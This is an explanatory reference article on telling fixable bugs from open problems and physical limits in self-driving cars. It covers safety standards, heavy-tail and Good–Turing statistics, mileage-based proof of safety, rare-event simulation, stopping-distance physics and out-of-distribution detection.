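# Whether engineers' published accounts can tell which self-driving failures are fixable bugs and which are unsolved in principle

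## What makes a self-driving failure fixable or unsolved

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software to drive through traffic without a human steering, accelerating or braking. Several companies run such cars as taxis. The largest American operator, Waymo, began as a Google project in 2009 and has covered more than 200 million miles with no human driving, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The cars' failures, some of them harmful, may come from a mistake that a programmer can correct quickly, a problem for which nobody has a good method, or a situation in which no software could have helped. The difference matters to people who share the road with these cars because a problem without a good method, unlike a corrected mistake, which should stay fixed, will come back in new forms for as long as the cars drive.

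Outsiders cannot inspect the software, so they depend on what other people publish about it. The most promising sources are first-hand accounts, which are descriptions of a failure or problem by someone who built, operated or technically examined the system. Examples include an engineer's conference talk and an investigator's report based on a car's own logs. A passenger's video is not a first-hand account in this sense, because the passenger has no access to what the software computed. The term refers only to where the knowledge comes from and does not mean that the account is impartial, since many first-hand accounts come from companies with something to sell.

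### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h and a delivery van is stopped half in the lane. A cyclist thirty metres ahead of the car will soon have to swing out around the van. In the classical software design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a chain of separate modules handles this situation.

Sensing comes first. Cameras record colour and can read signs, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures speed. A localisation step compares these readings with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception then turns the measurements into a list of objects, such as a stationary van and a cyclist moving at 18 km/h about a metre from the kerb. Prediction forecasts where each of them will go over the next several seconds, and might give a high probability to the cyclist moving left. Planning chooses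 a path and speed, perhaps slowing the car to stay behind the cyclist. Control converts that plan into brake pressure and steering angle. These steps repeat many times a second.

If the car passes the cyclist much too closely, engineers with a modular system can replay the log and inspect what each module passed to the next. If the cyclist is missing from the perception module's list, they look at perception; if the list is right but the forecast has the cyclist riding straight through the van, they look at prediction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this design with a "relatively interpretable failure surface", but also notes that each handover loses information. The cyclist may have glanced over a shoulder in view of the camera, but if perception passes on only a box and a velocity, prediction never receives the glance. Errors also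 pass from one module to the next, a drawback that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists alongside the benefits. The module with the first visibly wrong output is therefore a good place to start looking, but the cause may be an earlier error or information lost in a handover.

A system trained end to end learns to turn sensor data into driving as a single task. Training adjusts all its layers together, based on how well the system drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the turning point because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network. In their account, the network first learns to imitate competent human drivers. Engineers then reward it for safe behaviour in edge cases, which are rare situations that a system was not designed for or handles badly.

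If a car of this kind passes the cyclist too closely, there may be no line of code that sets the passing distance. Engineers collect or simulate more scenes with cyclists and vans, then retrain the car and test it. Retraining changes a very large number of internal values at once, some of which also affect how the car behaves around prams and parked lorries. Engineers who then say they fixed the problem mean that it became rarer in tests, which is a weaker claim than they could make after correcting a line of code.

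The contrast is less sharp in practice than the names suggest. Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term and point out that many such systems keep learned intermediate structure, such as maps of occupied space. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that still produces explicit objects and road layouts, with a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path. Waymo's engineers argue that a pure end-to-end design risks failures nobody can explain, and Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued against single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so its argument deserves some skepticism. Nebot and Berrio Perez view end-to-end learning more favourably, and read early operational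 evidence as a sign that it copes with the long tail, the many kinds of rare situation that together account for a substantial share of the remaining failures.

Waymo's account describes its repair process step by step. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Other software generates better alternatives, and engineers train the driving model on them. A simulator then tests the retrained model while the Critic verifies the fix. After that, a safety review decides whether to release it. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so all three could share its blind spots.

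### Where the car drives, and who stands behind it

Each company designs its self-driving system for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called the operational design domain. A domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h, with no snow. A failure inside the domain is evidence against the design, while a failure outside it first raises the question of why the car was driving there.

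Responsibility for watching the road varies too. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a human driver, who must watch the road and step in when needed. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system has no such limits on where or when it can drive. The levels describe the role the designers assigned, regardless of what people do, so a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system is still the driver under the standard.

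The same software error therefore leaves a different record in a driverless taxi than in a car with driver assistance. If a driverless taxi misses a cyclist, the error becomes an incident. With driver assistance, the driver brakes and the event may leave no public record, or it becomes a crash blamed on the driver's inattention. Waymo's engineers similarly argue that human supervisors resolve novel situations without realizing it.

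Driverless cars also have human support through remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or confirmation to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, defines it as guidance without direct control, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Delay is a good reason for that exclusion. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels more than three metres in that time, not counting the human's reaction time.

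Remote driving differs from remote assistance in that the distant human steers the car. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes that developers choose between the two based on the operational design domain and the situations they expect in it. The boundary is not always clear. Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

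Remote assistance makes failures harder to classify. When a car meets a road layout that its software cannot resolve, a person resolves it, and the passengers notice only a pause. How often this happens would be a fair measure of what remains unsolved, but all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to give the figure. Waymo did disclose that it has about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, which together drive over four million miles a week. If every request took one minute and the assistants did nothing else, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week, or one for about every six miles. The true rate could be anywhere below that, so the staffing figure rules out little besides constant supervision.

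### Three classes of failure

A fixable defect is a failure with an identified cause that known engineering methods can remove without causing comparable harm elsewhere. Suppose an update leaves a car's camera clock running 80 milliseconds behind its lidar clock. When an oncoming cyclist is closing at 15 metres per second, the two sensors place the cyclist in positions 1.2 metres apart, and the car brakes for a second cyclist who does not exist. Engineers compare the clocks and correct the offset, which removes these false duplicates for all moving objects.

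An open problem is a class of failure for which no known method performs adequately, though no one has shown that such a method is impossible. For example, a bystander might direct traffic after a collision, waving cars through a red light with improvised gestures. Reading those gestures would be an open problem if every method tried so far misread one such scene in ten and more training data helped only slowly. Human drivers usually manage, which is a reason to expect that software could. A problem that was open five years ago may be routine today. Waymo now describes using a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to help interpret a police officer's hand signals.

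A limit in principle is a failure that no software could avoid under the stated conditions, because of physics, missing information or a proved result. For example, a car doing 50 km/h with no room to swerve cannot avoid hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van eight metres ahead. The car's shortest stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 12 metres, even if the software reacts instantly.

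The collision in that example is unavoidable only under the stated conditions, which include the car's speed. At 30 km/h the same car needs only 4.3 metres to stop, which leaves more than 0.4 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes. Software that slows down beside parked vans would have avoided the collision. Someone who calls a crash unavoidable has usually assumed a fixed speed, perhaps without noticing.

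In a looser sense, a problem is also unsolved if the known solution costs too much. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware on a Waymo car, with its lidar and radar, costs an order of magnitude more than that on a comparably capable Tesla, which relies on cameras. They judge the cost of elaborate sensors and constantly updated maps manageable for a commercial fleet but far less practical for privately owned cars. If radar resolves some failure in fog, that failure is fixable for the fleet operator but may still be unsolved for the maker of a camera-only car. A solution can also make the car impractical to use. A car that stopped for every ambiguous shape would hit very few of them, but it would stop too often for anyone to want to ride in it.

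A problem may also be unsolved only outside a chosen domain. An operator that keeps its cars off the road when it snows has no snow failures, but it has also learned nothing about driving in snow. Limiting the domain is legitimate engineering, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret, and the operator faces the unsolved problem again when it expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo had put driverless cars in 15 American cities and that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for.

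### Why two safety standards draw a different line

The car industry already has an official way to divide failures, set out in two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Some failures are random, such as those caused by a memory chip wearing out. Others are systematic, such as those caused by a programming error. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its definition from the parent standard of ISO 26262, defines these as failures that follow deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. ISO 26262 does not cover whether a system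 that works exactly as designed is good enough, and another part of the series expressly excludes "nominal performance" (ISO, 2018).

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that omission by covering hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Some come from a gap in the specification, such as leaving out an uncommon road sign. Others come from a performance insufficiency, meaning that every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Under the standard's definitions, an insufficiency does harm only when a specific feature of the scene, called a triggering condition, activates it. The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy at telling the two apart, and the triggering condition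 is whatever about that sign, on that road, led to the mistake.

Whether a failure is a malfunction or a performance insufficiency does not determine whether engineers can fix it. Failing to recognize an uncommon road sign is a performance insufficiency, yet an engineer can add the sign to the specification and train the system on it within weeks. Some malfunctions are harder to repair. The ISO 26262 vocabulary describes intermittent faults that appear and vanish, sometimes because a component is about to fail and sometimes because of irregular timing, and a team may spend months tracking one down. Engineers cannot eliminate random hardware failures, so they add backups until a dangerous combination of failures is improbable enough.

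The two standards are also meant for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not whether the underlying problem has been solved. ISO 21448 lets a developer deal with an insufficiency by improving the system, restricting what it does, or handing control to someone else. A car that is restricted from driving in fog can therefore meet the standard while driving in fog remains as hard as before. ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard on the grounds that they call for different measures. So when a company reports that a failure was "not a malfunction", readers can tell which standard applies, but not whether anyone knows how to prevent the next such failure.

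### Five questions, and a car that brakes for steam

Outsiders need a different test, one they can apply to a published account. The following five questions were written for this reference and don't come from any standard.

1. Has anyone located the cause? "A software issue" locates nothing. A named module, with its input and its wrong output, does.
2. Can anyone reproduce the failure? Engineers who can bring it about at will can also check whether a change removes it.
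3. Does the repair cover variants, or only the exact scene that caused the trouble?
4. Does the repair cause harm elsewhere?
5. Does the failure return once the repaired cars are back on the road?

There is good evidence that a failure is fixable when engineers can reproduce it, find its cause, and make a lasting repair that also works on variants of the failure and does no comparable harm. Repeated repairs that never work on the variants suggest an open problem, but this evidence is weaker because a team may have failed for lack of time or money. Failed repairs, however many, cannot show that a problem is unsolvable in principle, which takes an argument from physics or from missing information.

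In an invented case, a driverless taxi travelling at 40 km/h on a cold morning brakes hard for steam rising from a manhole, and the van behind nearly hits it.

The cause is fairly easy to find in the log. Lidar pulses bounced off water droplets in the steam and produced a dense, upright cluster of points. The perception software labelled the cluster an unknown obstacle, and the planning software responded correctly to an obstacle. Radar had detected nothing solid, but the software that combines the sensor data gave radar little weight because a real pedestrian also returns a much weaker radar echo than a car does. Nothing malfunctioned. In ISO 21448's terms, the steam was the triggering condition, and the perception software's inability to tell droplets from solid matter was the performance insufficiency.

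Engineers reproduce the failure by feeding the recording through the same software, which makes the same hard stop every time. But the traffic in a recording does not respond to anything the car does, as Waymo's engineers stress in their account of testing. Replay can show that the new software no longer brakes. To find out what the van does when the taxi merely slows down, the team needs a simulation in which the van reacts.

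The quickest repair is to mark the manhole on the map and program the car to ignore obstacles of that shape there, but this works for only one manhole. Steam also comes out of laundry vents, exhaust hangs behind lorries in winter, wind lifts dust off building sites, and tyres throw up spray. To handle these cases too, a team has to solve the more general problem of recognising matter that reflects light but that a car can safely drive through.

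Suppose the team tries to do this by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes. In 1,000 recorded scenes with steam or spray, the number with needless braking falls from 300 to 20. But in 1,000 scenes where mist partly hides a person, the number of people missed rises from one to six. Missing a person is worse than braking needlessly, so by the definition above the team has not fixed the defect. A second attempt gives radar more weight and tracks how the cluster changes shape over half a second. This version brakes needlessly in 40 scenes and misses one person, the same number as the old software. That is much closer to a repair, because it uses information the old software neglected. A car without radar would need another source for that information.

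Finding out whether the failure returns will take the longest. If the company releases the new software in March, having no steam incidents by August means little, because the weather has removed the trigger. The following January is a better test, provided that later retraining has not undone the repair. Even then, deciding how many miles without an incident are enough requires the statistics of rare events. An account published in April, however frank, cannot include this evidence.

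Whether the steam failure counts as fixable also depends on how broadly it is described. Braking at that particular manhole was a fixable defect, and a map edit fixed it. Braking for harmless airborne matter in general might be an open problem, depending on how well the second attempt handles dust and exhaust. If a plume is thick enough to hide a person from every sensor on the car, software cannot detect the person and can only slow the car down. An engineer who writes that the team "fixed the steam problem" could be right about the manhole but lead readers to think the broader problems were fixed too.

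## What theory says about rare situations and hard limits

A repair that works on one manhole helps very little if thousands of other things on the road each rarely cause similar trouble. How much it helps depends on how a car's failures are spread across different kinds of situation, as simple probability can show.

### Why repairing every surprise may not be enough

If each kind of situation a car cannot handle occurs at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance that it has not yet occurred after m miles is e^(−rm). Over a billion miles, a kind that occurs once per 100 million miles has about one chance in 22,000 of not appearing. A kind that occurs once per 100 billion miles has a 99% chance of not appearing. Engineers who learn only from what happens on the road cannot fix a kind that has not yet appeared, so even if they fix all the others, the remaining failure rate is the sum of the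 rates of the unseen kinds. One unseen kind that occurs once per 100 billion miles adds little risk, but a hundred thousand of them together cause a failure every million miles on average.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used this point to argue against relying on test mileage. He compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, and for each car all the kinds are equally common. Each car drives a billion miles, and engineers then fix every kind of surprise that turned up. The table's counts of kinds met exactly once follow from Koopman's assumptions.

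| | Short list (100 kinds) | Long list (100,000 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | all 100, about ten times each | about 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the repairs | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

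The two cars have the same failure rate before the repairs. Afterwards, one is nearly free of surprises, while the other's failure rate has fallen by 1% after a billion miles of testing and almost a thousand successful repairs. Every defect repaired in the second car could meet all the conditions for being fixable, and the car would still be about as dangerous as before.

Koopman calls a long tail of this kind a heavy tail. Whether real roads have one is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject put a question mark after the words "heavy tail distribution". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of a paper on the argument, Koopman wrote only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Koopman is more confident in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, treating the heavy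 tail as the expected case and putting a solution at least a decade away, if one is possible at all. Koopman supports this with experience and examples, but no measured distribution.

Some of the examples show where so many kinds of rare situations could come from. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. Familiar things can also cause trouble in combination. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign will soon walk away, and the car can go, but if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations.

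Most of those combinations need no special treatment, though. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) counts a rare combination as an edge case only if it has a new effect on the system. An icy road with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian is unusual, but it isn't an edge case for a car that can handle it without extra design work.

The two-car comparison also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise, and the argument depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose the 100,000 kinds on the long list fall into 100 families of 1,000, and a repair prompted by any member fixes its whole family. Each family then turns up about once every 100 million miles, and the long list behaves exactly like the short one. If each family had only 50 members, a billion miles of driving would reveal about 39% of the families, and repairing those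 would increase the gap between surprises to about 1.65 million miles.

So the length of the list depends partly on the software and how people repair it. Editing the map at one manhole leaves laundry vents and exhaust plumes on the list, whereas a perception system that learns to recognise harmless airborne matter removes them all. Developers have to measure how well more training data achieves this. Koopman has doubts, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman's explanation, offered as speculation, is that end-to-end learning makes bad habits hard to remove.

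Aerospace engineers call the cycle of operating a system and repairing whatever goes wrong "fly-fix-fly". Koopman, Kane and Black object that a repair may introduce a new fault. To rule that out by road testing alone, a company would have to restart its mileage count from zero after every repair. They also object to treating surprises as independent. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a blizzard or Halloween costumes could make many cars fail at once, before engineers have had time to learn from the first failure.

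### Estimating how much is still unseen

A count of failures cannot show whether a real car has a short or long list of possible kinds of failure, since both of Koopman's cars met about 1,000 surprises. The number of kinds that occurred exactly once is much more informative.

The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on breaking the German Enigma cipher. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that they needed to assign probabilities to things they had not yet observed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

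Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why the estimator works. If we set aside one surprise from a log of 1,000, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 exactly when its kind appears once in the whole log. If we repeat this for every entry, the share that would have been new equals the share of entries that are singletons, meaning their kind was seen only once. Strictly speaking, this estimates the chance of novelty after 999 surprises instead of 1,000, which makes no practical difference.

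Suppose two companies each log 1,000 surprises over a billion miles. In the first log, 400 kinds of surprise appear only once, so about 40% of the next surprises will be of new kinds. In the second, only 20 kinds appear once, so about 2% will be. If both companies then repair every kind they have seen, perfectly and without side effects, the first can expect a surprise every 2.5 million miles and the second one every 50 million. Both started with the same failure rate, so a published rate alone would have made them look equally mature.

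Chance cannot explain a gap that wide. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same statistics to text and quotes a bound on how much the true unseen share varies by chance. With 1,000 observations, the share has less than a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 5.5 percentage points. The estimate also varies from one log to another, but far too little to turn 2% into 40%.

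The assumptions behind the Good–Turing estimate are a bigger concern than the sample size. The estimate requires independent observations from a distribution that stays the same. If one flood confuses forty cars, the log gains forty sightings of one kind, which lowers the proportion of singletons and makes the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of situation too low. Moving into a new city changes the distribution.

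Repairs distort the count in the opposite direction. If engineers fix each kind of surprise as soon as it first appears, each kind enters the log only once. The estimate would then be 100% even if the car had only ten kinds left to find. To avoid this, engineers have to record familiar situations when they recur, even if the new software handles them well.

The estimate also depends on what engineers count as a kind. Engineers who file manhole steam, laundry steam and winter exhaust separately have three singletons, while engineers who file them all under "airborne matter" have one kind with three sightings and no singletons. The same log could therefore give an estimate of 40% or 2%, depending on the labels. Labels suit this purpose if they group surprises that a single repair would fix, but only the people making the repairs know which surprises those are, and a company that wants to look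 mature has a reason to use broad labels.

Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes a simpler measure, the rate at which surprises arrive. A surprise is something missing from the requirements or from the team's understanding of the world. Ordinary programming mistakes don't count, because the team knew what the software was supposed to do. This distinction resembles the one between a malfunction and a performance insufficiency, and it too doesn't establish which failures engineers can fix. But it does keep a burst of coding errors from being mistaken for evidence about conditions on the road.

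*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the species-counting idea to software testing. It treats program behaviours as species, so that a tester who has found no vulnerability after a week can estimate the risk that one remains. For learned systems, seeing a situation once may not be enough, because a network rarely learns to handle a situation from one training example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a system has encountered fewer than some chosen number of times.

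*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the unseen share has a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution. This matters little when the share is 40%, but a great deal when a company wants to show that unseen dangers make up one event in a million and the truth might be ten in a million. The estimate also counts every surprise equally, whether it is a needless stop or a missed pedestrian.

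### What miles without a death can prove

Statisticians can also put an upper limit on a car's overall rate of fatal crashes without sorting the crashes by type. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as their benchmark.

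If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is (1 − F)^m, which is almost exactly e^(−Fm) when F is very small. A car as deadly as the average human driver could still avoid a death by luck, so Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which the probability of such luck is only 5%. Setting e^(−Fm) equal to 0.05 gives m = −ln(0.05)/F. With the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, that is 2.996/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Because 2.996 is close to 3, statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

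A death-free run of that length would show with 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car that is truly 20% safer would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving the improvement at the same confidence level. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

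Commercial driving has come close to the first of those figures but is still far from the second. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported in September that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million driverless miles. At more than four million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million soon afterwards, but reaching 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

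Driving 275 million miles passes the test only if nobody died. One death raises the necessary distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's published comparisons don't show whether it has passed because they combine deaths with serious injuries. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported that over 220 million miles it had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, regardless of fault.

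Evidence about less severe crashes accumulates much faster. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. At those rates, Waymo would have roughly 64 crashes over that distance and human drivers about 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

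*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the RAND method, along with estimates by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that approximation. Their estimates in the billions of miles do use it, but they involve dozens of expected deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

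In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) makes objections that are harder to answer. Every software update, and every change in the places where the cars drive, may invalidate the experience gathered before it. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock noted that the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and against that rate a death-free run of 173 million miles would have been enough.

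Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had argued more generally in 1993 that testing cannot confirm, in any realistic time, the extremely low failure rates needed in software whose failure could kill many people. By the rule of three, showing at most one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Koopman, Kane and Black cite this work in arguing against fly-fix-fly, which needs an infeasible amount of operation and usually assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. Because the argument concerns only what testing can prove, a car might already be safe enough without anyone being able to demonstrate it from mileage.

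### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Rarity also makes training harder. Training software improves a neural network through small adjustments to its internal values, choosing the direction of each one by averaging over many examples. If only a few examples contain anything useful about avoiding crashes, the rest add noise to the average. Liu and Feng (2022) formalized this as a theorem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

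They divide driving into ordinary events, whose contributions to the adjustment cancel out on average, and critical events, which carry the useful signal. An engineer could average over all events or set the contribution of every ordinary event to zero, and both methods give the right direction on average. But if individual contributions are about as large in ordinary events as in critical ones, the first method's variance is at least 1/p times the second's, where p is the proportion of critical events. Averaging over n times as many examples only divides the variance by n, so if one event in a million is critical, the first method needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision.

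The argument depends heavily on the condition about equally large contributions, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the start of training, when a network's internal values are random. A network that already drives well should need little adjustment in ordinary traffic, so the penalty ought to shrink as training goes on. They also wrote that no Level 4 cars were commercially available and that automated cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's record since then suggests that engineers could overcome the curse, serious as it was, at least for common types of crash.

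Their first proposed remedy is to train on the critical events alone, which requires someone to identify them. A network has to learn both from crashes and from near misses it handled well. Even in a recording of a crash, most of the seconds before the other driver swerved may contain nothing worth learning.

Engineers can use simulation to produce rare events on demand. In a method called importance sampling, they make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then correct for the change. If they make sudden swerves 1,000 times as frequent as on real roads, they count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) tried an adaptive version on a complete driving system in a highway scenario. It estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary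 random simulation, and 10 to 300 times faster than road testing for each processor in use. With 1,000 processors, it would be 10,000 to 300,000 times faster than road testing, mostly because many simulations would run at once.

Such methods have trouble with long, crowded scenes. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of this type cover short scenes with few other road users. Engineers also need to decide what counts as a failure in the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. No simple rule can label that manoeuvre correct or incorrect, so they measure how close the car comes to a collision.

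A more basic weakness is that a simulator can estimate the probability of a crash only under the traffic conditions its designers included. If they didn't think of steam, for example, it has zero probability in the simulation. Koopman made this criticism of both simulation and closed test tracks in a 2018 talk. Mcity (2019), a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, proposed combining accelerated tests of common crash types with checks of everyday competence and deliberately difficult cases. This widens the range of tests but still covers only situations that someone has thought of.

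Researchers also haven't agreed on when to stop testing. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that one can always find another type of scenario. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues including Strigini (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, still list when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk as unanswered questions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident might cost more than anyone can pay. That would be a strong reason to call the long tail an open problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem has no solution, because a method that repaired whole families of failures would change the cost.

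### Collisions that physics makes unavoidable

Physics, by contrast, does provide proofs. The earlier example of a child running out from behind a van assumed that the software reacts instantly. With a delay t before the brakes act, a car with speed v and deceleration a needs vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 11 metres per second, or about 40 km/h, the car travels 3.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 8.6 metres, or about 12 metres in total. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

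Better software could shorten the delay, but even with no delay, the car would need 8.6 metres to stop and would still be moving at about 11 km/h on impact. The collision is therefore unavoidable at that starting speed, though a shorter delay could make it much less severe.

The car could have stopped in time from a speed of at most about 8.7 metres per second, or 31 km/h, which is the speed at which 0.3v + v²/14 equals 8 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, that limit falls to about 25 km/h. To check a claim that such a crash was unavoidable, a reader therefore needs both the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian became visible.

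The same formula shows why no car can rule out every such collision. To be sure of stopping for someone who steps out from between parked vans 3 metres ahead, the car would have to pass every van at 17 km/h or less. As the possible gap shrinks towards zero, so does the safe speed. Driving past hidden spaces therefore always carries some risk, and people have to decide how much to accept, however good the software is.

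### Cars that wait for certainty

A planner that tries to avoid nearly all risk may stop moving. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in their 2010 work on robots that move through crowds. The robot forecasts where each person might go, but the forecasts spread out until they cover every path ahead, so it finds no safe way to move.

A driverless taxi might need to turn across a busy pavement where ten people are walking. If its software assigns each of them an independent 5% chance of stepping into the taxi's path, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. If the planner's limit is 1%, the taxi will wait for as long as people keep coming.

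Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of each person's movements would not be enough to stop the taxi from freezing. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles leaves this out. If the taxi edges forward and each person's chance of walking into it falls to 0.1% because they see it coming, the combined risk drops to about 1% and the taxi can go. The freeze came from a mistaken assumption in the model, so it is not a limit in principle. Predicting how much room strangers will make is still hard, though, and a planner that overestimates this will eventually drive at someone who wasn't looking.

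### Whether a car can tell that a situation is new

A car that cannot handle a situation might at least recognise it as unfamiliar, slow down and call a remote assistant. In a 2026 essay, Koopman lists this recognition first among the requirements for safe remote assistance, and calls it a huge technical challenge because learned systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar input. Researchers call the task out-of-distribution detection. A system is trained on examples from one distribution, such as daytime traffic in Phoenix. It later receives examples from both that distribution and another, and has to tell which are which.

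Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. They used a standard definition of learning, which requires that an algorithm with enough data will probably come close to the best possible rule. Roughly, the difficulty is that the algorithm has no unfamiliar examples to train on, so wherever it draws the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, some unfamiliar distribution may fall on the wrong side.

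The same paper says that some conditions of its impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and it gives exact conditions under which learning is possible in several practical settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar examples never coincide. But it also turns several negative results into positive ones by allowing the amount of data needed to vary from case to case, instead of fixing one amount for all cases.

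The result that applies most directly to driving is that no rule can perfectly separate a familiar scene from a new one if both can produce identical sensor readings. Suppose a particular cluster of a few lidar points at 100 metres comes from an empty plastic bag 99 times in 100 and from an unfamiliar solid object once. The car can brake every time, making 99 needless stops for each useful one, or drive on every time and hit the object. More training will not help, because the readings contain no information that distinguishes the bag from the object.

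Still, this holds only for that set of readings at that distance. At 60 metres, the lidar returns more points and the two objects might look different. A car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) needs about 73 metres to stop under the same braking assumptions, so it can't wait until then to brake. At 97 km/h, it can stop within 60 metres. Slowing modestly when the first ambiguous points appear would therefore let the car wait for the extra points and still stop in time.

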